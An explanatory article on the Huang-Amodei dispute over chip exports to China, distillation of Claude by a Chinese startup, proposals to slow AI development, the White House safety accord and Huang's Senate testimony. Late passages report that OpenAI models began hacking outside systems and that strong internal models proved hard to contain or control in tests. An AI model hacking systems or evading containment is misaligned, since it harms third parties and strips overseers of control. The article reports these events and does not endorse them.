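If China's chip industry were a tenth the size of the rest of the world's and doubled every year while the rest grew 25% a year, it would catch up in about five years. This shows why Huang is worried, but small industries rarely keep doubling for that long. The calculation also covers only sales, and a company can sell many chips that are too weak to train a frontier model.

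Huang was still making the case in April 2026, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", Technopolis News reported.

### China's own chips

The best test of Huang's argument about dependence came when the US allowed the H200 sales, and it went against him because Beijing refused most of the deliveries. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that China would rather create demand for its own chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia.

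Huang could reply that China behaves this way because the US has shown that it can cut off supplies at any time. That is plausible, but if years of bans have already convinced Beijing not to depend on Nvidia, a new offer of chips will not easily change its mind.

Huang's claim that bans help Chinese chipmakers has more support. James reported in August 2026 that Chinese-made chips had come to dominate the country's market, and that the H200 had probably arrived too late. Less competition from Nvidia must have helped Chinese chipmakers. But China also had other reasons to build a chip industry, and Anthropic's submission cited a forecast that China would invest $76 billion in it over 2025 and 2026. Nobody can say how much smaller the industry would be if Nvidia had kept selling freely.

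Anthropic's submission also compared the two countries' chips, using figures from 2025 or earlier.

| Chip | Year | Speed (trillion operations a second) | Power (watts) | Speed per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 2019 | 320 | 350 | 0.91 |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2024 | 2,500 | 1,200 | 2.08 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 780 | 750 | 1.04 |

Huawei started slightly ahead of Nvidia on speed per watt but ended up at half Nvidia's level. It can still build a system as fast as Nvidia's by connecting more chips, as Anthropic acknowledged, but the system uses far more electricity. That is a smaller problem for China than it would be for the US if, as Huang says, China has twice as much energy as the US.

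The bigger problem is making enough chips. Export controls also stop Chinese factories from buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Anthropic reported that only about 20% of Huawei's 910B chips were free of defects when they left the factory, and that the figure had not improved in five years. These figures are old by industry standards, and Huawei may have improved since. If it has not, Chinese companies may be buying domestic chips because Beijing wants them to, even though they cannot get enough to match American companies.

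### How far behind are Chinese models?

People who follow the industry have for some time estimated that China is well under a year behind in AI. Amodei put DeepSeek 7 to 10 months behind in January 2025, and Huang's estimate in December was about six months. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that China was just months behind, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI's Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026). IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reported that experts who objected to the June restrictions on Anthropic's models also called Chinese open-weight models "only months behind".

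These estimates are informal, and some come from people with an interest in the answer. But they agree fairly well, and none suggests that the gap has grown to years. This is disappointing for anyone who expected America's advantage in computing power to widen its lead.

One explanation is that the controls backfired. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that they might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. Amodei answered in his essay that the controls were not the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations, and that American companies would soon copy those innovations. His second point is stronger, because everyone can use a published efficiency technique, and those with more chips gain more from it.

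Another explanation is that Chinese companies have been using American chips. Technopolis News reported that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the US has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. Dan Fisher-Owens, a lawyer who specialises in export rules, thinks companies may have trained the models in data centres outside China. If so, no ban has worked so far, and the small gap is not evidence of what an effective one would do.

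China probably got much more computing power by renting it abroad than by buying H200s, so the legal sales seem to have been the smaller problem, even though they attracted most of the argument. Amodei's 2025 figures imply a price of roughly $20,000 a chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy at most about 120,000 H200s, far fewer than the millions he was worried about. The investment bank Jefferies expects the November rule to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue in a year, though some of that loss would come from customers with no link to China who might be put off by the new licences.

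### The accusation against Moonshot

In July 2026 the White House's top science official accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup, of copying Anthropic's technology to build its Kimi model, and said Moonshot had probably used Nvidia chips to do it. Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* mentioned the accusation alongside its interview with Huang. On the same day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese companies over "industrial-scale distillation attacks".

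Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. A company sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, then trains its own model to produce similar answers. This costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Developers routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic does not let competitors distill Claude.

Axios did not report what evidence the official had, so this remains an accusation. Using Nvidia chips would not in itself have been illegal, since Moonshot could have bought them before a ban or rented them abroad.

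If the accusation is true, it helps Amodei's case in one way, because a leading Chinese company still needed American chips. It is awkward for Huang, since Moonshot's dependence on Nvidia didn't stop it from competing with Anthropic. Nvidia can keep its lead in chips while American AI companies lose theirs in models. But export controls may not prevent distillation, which takes far fewer chips than developing a frontier model. A company might copy much of Claude's ability with the chips it can already get, and Anthropic would have to stop that by detecting and blocking the accounts involved.

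### What chips have to do with a slowdown

Amodei connects chip sales with the risk of catastrophe. At Davos he said that competition with China was the main reason AI companies could not slow down, according to SmarterX. If the US did not sell the chips, he argued, the race would be "a question of competition between me and Demis [Hassabis]", which he was very confident they could work out. The slowdown he proposed eight months later could start in democratic countries alone, with the export controls still in place.

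The size of the American lead therefore limits how long a slowdown could last. If American companies are six months ahead and cut their speed in half while Chinese companies carry on as before, the Americans lose half a month of their lead every month, and after a year it is gone. By then they have delayed their own progress by six months. A gentler slowdown would last longer but produce the same total delay, because every month of delay uses up a month of the lead.

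Amodei wants to delay critical capabilities by "even a year or two". Companies in democracies lead China by about six months, so China would pass them if they alone delayed that long. To prevent this, he would need either a much larger lead, which export controls are meant to provide, or an agreement with China to slow down too. This reasoning is inferred from his proposals rather than stated by him, and it assumes that Chinese companies can keep up their pace without help. If they rely heavily on copying American models, as the Moonshot accusation suggests, they would slow down when the Americans did, and the lead would last longer.

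His reasons for wanting a lead have also changed. In 2025 he hoped the US could make its advantage permanent by using AI to build better AI. By September 2026 he was urging great caution about that process, but a country that held back from it would give up what was supposed to make its lead last. The remaining use for the lead is to buy time for safety research, a more modest aim that China might find easier to accept. Still, Chinese officials may not want to discuss a joint slowdown with a government that is trying to keep them behind.

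Huang argues instead that fear of AI could weaken the American lead. He told CSIS, without giving a source, that 80% of people in China would say AI will do more good than harm, while in the US it would be "the other way around". He blamed "science fiction" descriptions of AI and warned that the country that applies a technology first and most widely wins. As an example, he claimed that Britain invented electricity but the US used it faster. In July 2026 he told Axios that overreacting to AI could weaken America's competitive edge. On this view, Amodei's warnings help China because they make Americans slower to use AI.

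The two men are also measuring different leads, though neither puts it that way. Amodei cares about who has the most capable model, and selling chips shrinks that lead. Chip sales extend the lead Huang cares about, which is whose technology the world builds on and how widely people use it. Which lead matters more depends largely on how powerful AI becomes. If it remains a useful tool like electricity, being a few months ahead with the best model will matter little, and Huang is right to worry more about markets. If AI soon becomes smarter than almost everyone at almost everything, those few months could be decisive, and losing them would outweigh any gain in Chinese market share.

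## How did Anthropic respond, and what happened afterwards?

Neither Anthropic nor Amodei seems to have replied publicly to Huang's CBS interview. Nine days after it aired, both men attended a White House lunch where Huang reportedly questioned Amodei about his warnings, and their companies signed the same voluntary safety agreement, whose terms were closer to what Huang wanted. By early December, Congress was investigating Nvidia's chip sales, and Axios had reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their companies' strongest models were too dangerous to release.

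### Amodei's indirect answers

In July 2025, Amodei had called one of Huang's accusations an "outrageous lie." His silence this time may have been related to Anthropic's plan to sell shares, since US rules limit what a company can say publicly while it prepares an offering. This is a guess, and he continued to talk about AI risk in general.

Of his statements elsewhere, his November essay comes closest to an answer to Huang's 0% figure. He argued there that careful choices could make the risk of disaster very small but never exactly zero. The two statements do not quite contradict each other, though, because he was writing about disaster in general and Huang's figure was for 2030.

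Amodei also told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "on far more than I disagree with him", according to a senator's letter that Stan (2026) reported in *‘Panic-inducing’*. The quotation does not show which of Coxon's views he shares. Coxon had called the companies' safety work inadequate and objected to private companies deciding such things alone, and Amodei could agree with both points without thinking that AI might kill everyone by 2030. But the remark gives Huang some excuse for treating the two men's warnings as one.

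### Who took which side

Most public reactions concerned the wider dispute, which had begun before the interview. Hinton gave the most prominent reply to Huang from a researcher, in the Guardian in October, after Huang had attacked his forecasts on Ezra Klein's podcast. Hubinger had backed Coxon in September. Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that other AI researchers also supported Coxon's warning, while the Pentagon rejected it.

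The companies had also taken sides before Huang spoke to CBS. Martindale (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over safety fears* that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were calling for some form of outside governance, while Huang, Trump and the Chinese authorities dismissed the safety fears. Abril (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO renews call for AI slowdown as Nvidia's urges acceleration* that Altman had called at the Dreamforce conference for more rigorous security measures. Huang's main ally among the companies was Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who has also largely dismissed the idea that AI could threaten human existence.

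Martindale noticed that Western frontier developers favoured outside governance, while supporters of open-weight models were much less keen. This split roughly follows the companies' commercial interests, so the number on each side is weak evidence of who is right. Hinton's opinion is more informative because he no longer works for an AI company.

Huang's complaint about scaring the public also had support in the Senate. On 5 October Bernie Moreno, a Republican from Ohio, wrote to Amodei to criticise his "alarmist approach", citing Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's estimate and Amodei's own estimate of 25%. Moreno said he did not understand how Amodei could ask Americans to invest in Anthropic while "warning those same Americans that your product could ultimately lead to their extinction". He wanted Amodei to talk more about what AI could do for national security.

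Anthropic's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to a Reuters report cited in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). A company that thinks its product may be dangerous has to tell investors so, and leaving the warning out would have treated them worse. Moreno had a better point when he complained that the warnings do not tell people how AI can defend against the threats it creates. A model that is good at finding security holes can help defenders close them, and whether Amodei's forecast about hacking agents comes true depends partly on how well that works.

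### The White House lunch

Trump hosted the heads of several technology companies for lunch on 29 September. Amrith Ramkumar and Josh Dawsey of the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Huang and other technology leaders questioned Amodei about his public warnings, and that Amodei replied that it was important to be honest. *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026) relays their report, which is the only account of the conversation between Huang and Amodei.

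The executives agreed to sign a statement of principles on AI safety, then gathered around Trump outside the building and presented themselves as a united industry.

The account is short and its sources are anonymous, so it is unclear what Huang asked or how heated the conversation became. If it is accurate, it is the closest thing to a direct reply to Huang's charge of "ulterior reasons", because Amodei gave his own reason for speaking out. People with hidden motives would also call themselves honest, but Amodei seems to have stood by his warnings in front of a president who had called the risks a hoax and executives who wanted him to sound more cheerful.

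Axios reported that Huang was also leading a push to call AI "super intelligence", and Trump made that the government's preferred term on the day of the lunch.

### What the companies signed

The agreement is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, but Microsoft and Amazon, which also build AI models, did not. According to a Politico report that Stan cites, Zuckerberg drafted the accord and Huang helped win support for it among the AI companies. Huang was well placed to do this, since the other signatories all use Nvidia's chips.

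The accord is one page long. Trump called it "morally binding", which in practice means that a company can break it without a legal penalty. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", Basu reports. Going by the summary in Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the layers seem to be these:

1. Internal controls, which are the company's own rules for how its staff build, test and release models.
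2. Internal audits, in which other employees check that people follow those rules.
3. External audits, in which outsiders check the same thing.
4. Oversight by the board of directors, with some independence from the managers who run the company.

Large companies control their financial accounts in much the same way. One team keeps the books, another checks them, an outside firm audits them, and a committee of the board reads the results. This has worked fairly well for accounts, but it depends on a great deal of law, which the accord lacks. Accounting standards define a correct figure, regulators inspect the auditors, and executives can go to prison for lying to auditors.

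On 3 December the White House set deadlines for some of this, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The White House listed SpaceX, which owns xAI, instead of xAI.

The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Without a standard, an auditor can only check whether a company follows its own rules, which might be weak. This may not matter much if the standards arrive on time, since the first audits will take a while. But the value of the accord depends heavily on what the standards contain, especially whether they cover testing and training. A standard that covered only released products would not have helped prevent the Hugging Face break-in.

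### Whose requests did it meet?

| What they asked for | Who asked | What the accord provides |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks on safety | Both | Yes, through outside evaluators and auditors |
| Evaluators with continuing access, like an employee's | Amodei | Outside evaluators, but no reported promise of this access |
| Common safety standards | Amodei | Partly, with minimum standards for internal controls due in January |
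| Limits on the speed of development | Amodei | None reported |
| Legal requirements for every frontier developer | Amodei | No, though the text mentions possible future "laws or regulations" |
| No new laws on AI development | Huang | Yes, for now |
| Each company decides how fast to go | Huang | Yes |

The accord follows Huang's advice quite closely. It provides for the outside safety auditors he had backed and contains no new laws. At the White House, he said that "trust and innovation are not in conflict" and that safety is how companies earn trust. Nvidia also signed, so he accepted some obligations for his own company.

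Amodei got the beginning of his first step, outside scrutiny, but very little of the other two. Auditors are a weaker version of the embedded evaluators he had proposed, because they usually visit, ask for documents and write a report, while evaluators who stay inside a company can see problems that nobody thought to write down. Under the accord, the companies also hire their own auditors, which gives an auditor who wants to keep a client a reason to be lenient. The bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison don't have that incentive, because banks can't choose their supervisors.

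Amodei signed, but told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and, in Basu's view, treated the matter as settled. Amodei evidently disagreed, because his November essay still asked for legislation, including speed limits. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force, which would turn a success for Huang into something much closer to what Amodei wants.

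Some campaigners wanted more than either man. *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), described both the accord and the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Amodei's third step was a more tentative version of that demand.

On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report gave a reason to doubt that companies can police themselves. If it is right, OpenAI already had people who saw the danger but lacked managers who would act on their warnings. Another internal safety team would not fix that. The outside auditors and the board might, but only if the warnings reach them and they are willing to overrule the chief executive. OpenAI may have partly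 learned the lesson, since Altman said that it would delay its share listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". It was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the delay did not mean going without new money.

### Fears about unreleased models

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed anyone could safely release the companies' strongest internal models. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought engineers could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop.

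OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back. That seems to go further than its prospectus, which made clear that it would not slow down alone, but Anthropic did not commit to doing either.

The report supports part of each man's case. Huang says that companies should not release what they cannot control, and employees were arguing for that even though no law required it. Anthropic and OpenAI had also not released the models so far. But Huang told CBS and Klein that the industry could manage this through good engineering, and some of the engineers apparently doubted it.

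The rule Huang gave Klein about shutting labs may not apply yet, because "hard to contain" does not mean impossible to contain. Under his approach, the company decides when the rule applies, and a company with a very valuable unreleased model will be reluctant to conclude that it has lost control.

Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would protect customers, but Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. An internal model can still help build its successor, which is the process Amodei most wants to slow down. Keeping models internal would also leave the public less aware of how capable AI had become, because most people have to judge the risk by the models on sale, which would be weaker.

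The report is harder to assess because Axios found "many" worried employees but gave no number, and alarmed employees may be more willing to talk to journalists. But in their answers, both companies discussed slowing or holding back releases, which makes the general picture more believable.

### Huang's resignation, return and Senate testimony

Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November amid allegations about his private life. Four days later, Trump said he "would not mind" if the company took Huang back (CBS News, *Trump says he "would not mind" if Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang*). The board reinstated Huang on 23 November. Trump had called him twice during his absence, and Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board about Huang's return (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

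Nvidia's argument with Anthropic continued much as before, but the affair showed how strongly the White House favoured Huang. Olson notes that technology shares rose on the news of his return while Anthropic's fell, though she allows that investors may have preferred chipmakers to software companies that week. She also predicts that Huang will talk less openly about selling chips to China but might feel freer to sell them.

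The first half of that prediction held up on 3 December, when Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee about export controls. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he did not ask for more sales to China. He repeated his argument that the world's AI should run on American technology, but also wrote that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. Amodei could accept the second principle, but the two would still disagree about how many chips China should get and how advanced they should be.

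Most of the questions were about smuggling. Mollman and Feldman report that Huang conceded to Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, that smuggling was happening but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. His written statement was more cautious, saying he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it *believed* was diverting them to China. That could be true even if some customers were smugglers, provided Nvidia did not suspect them. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of repeatedly lying to justify his chip sales to China.

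The senators were less willing than the White House to leave matters to companies. Scott asked whether companies could be "entrusted with America's most sensitive technology without perpetual oversight", according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Scott was talking about chips, but Amodei raises much the same doubt about frontier models. Warren said Congress needed to "rein in" the unlimited development of AI and promised to fight for this in the next Congress, which her party will control.

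Huang said Nvidia had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, set up a board committee on national security and export controls, and deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. These changes are quite close to what the accord calls for at AI developers, with better internal controls and board oversight.

But Huang also wrote that he had come to see that "no company alone can stop smuggling", and that industry and government had to work on it together. Amodei similarly says that one company cannot achieve a slowdown alone. The problems differ because smugglers deliberately deceive Nvidia, while an AI company directly controls its own experiments. Still, Huang's experience with smuggling is an example of a company failing to see a danger that outsiders had warned about.

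His written statement does not mention AI catastrophe. In its only passage about the safety of AI itself, he defended open models, saying they help researchers examine AI and make it safer.

The Senate inquiry will continue. Pete Ricketts, a Republican from Nebraska, wants the committee to subpoena members of Nvidia's board. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, whose Commerce Department licenses chip exports, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.
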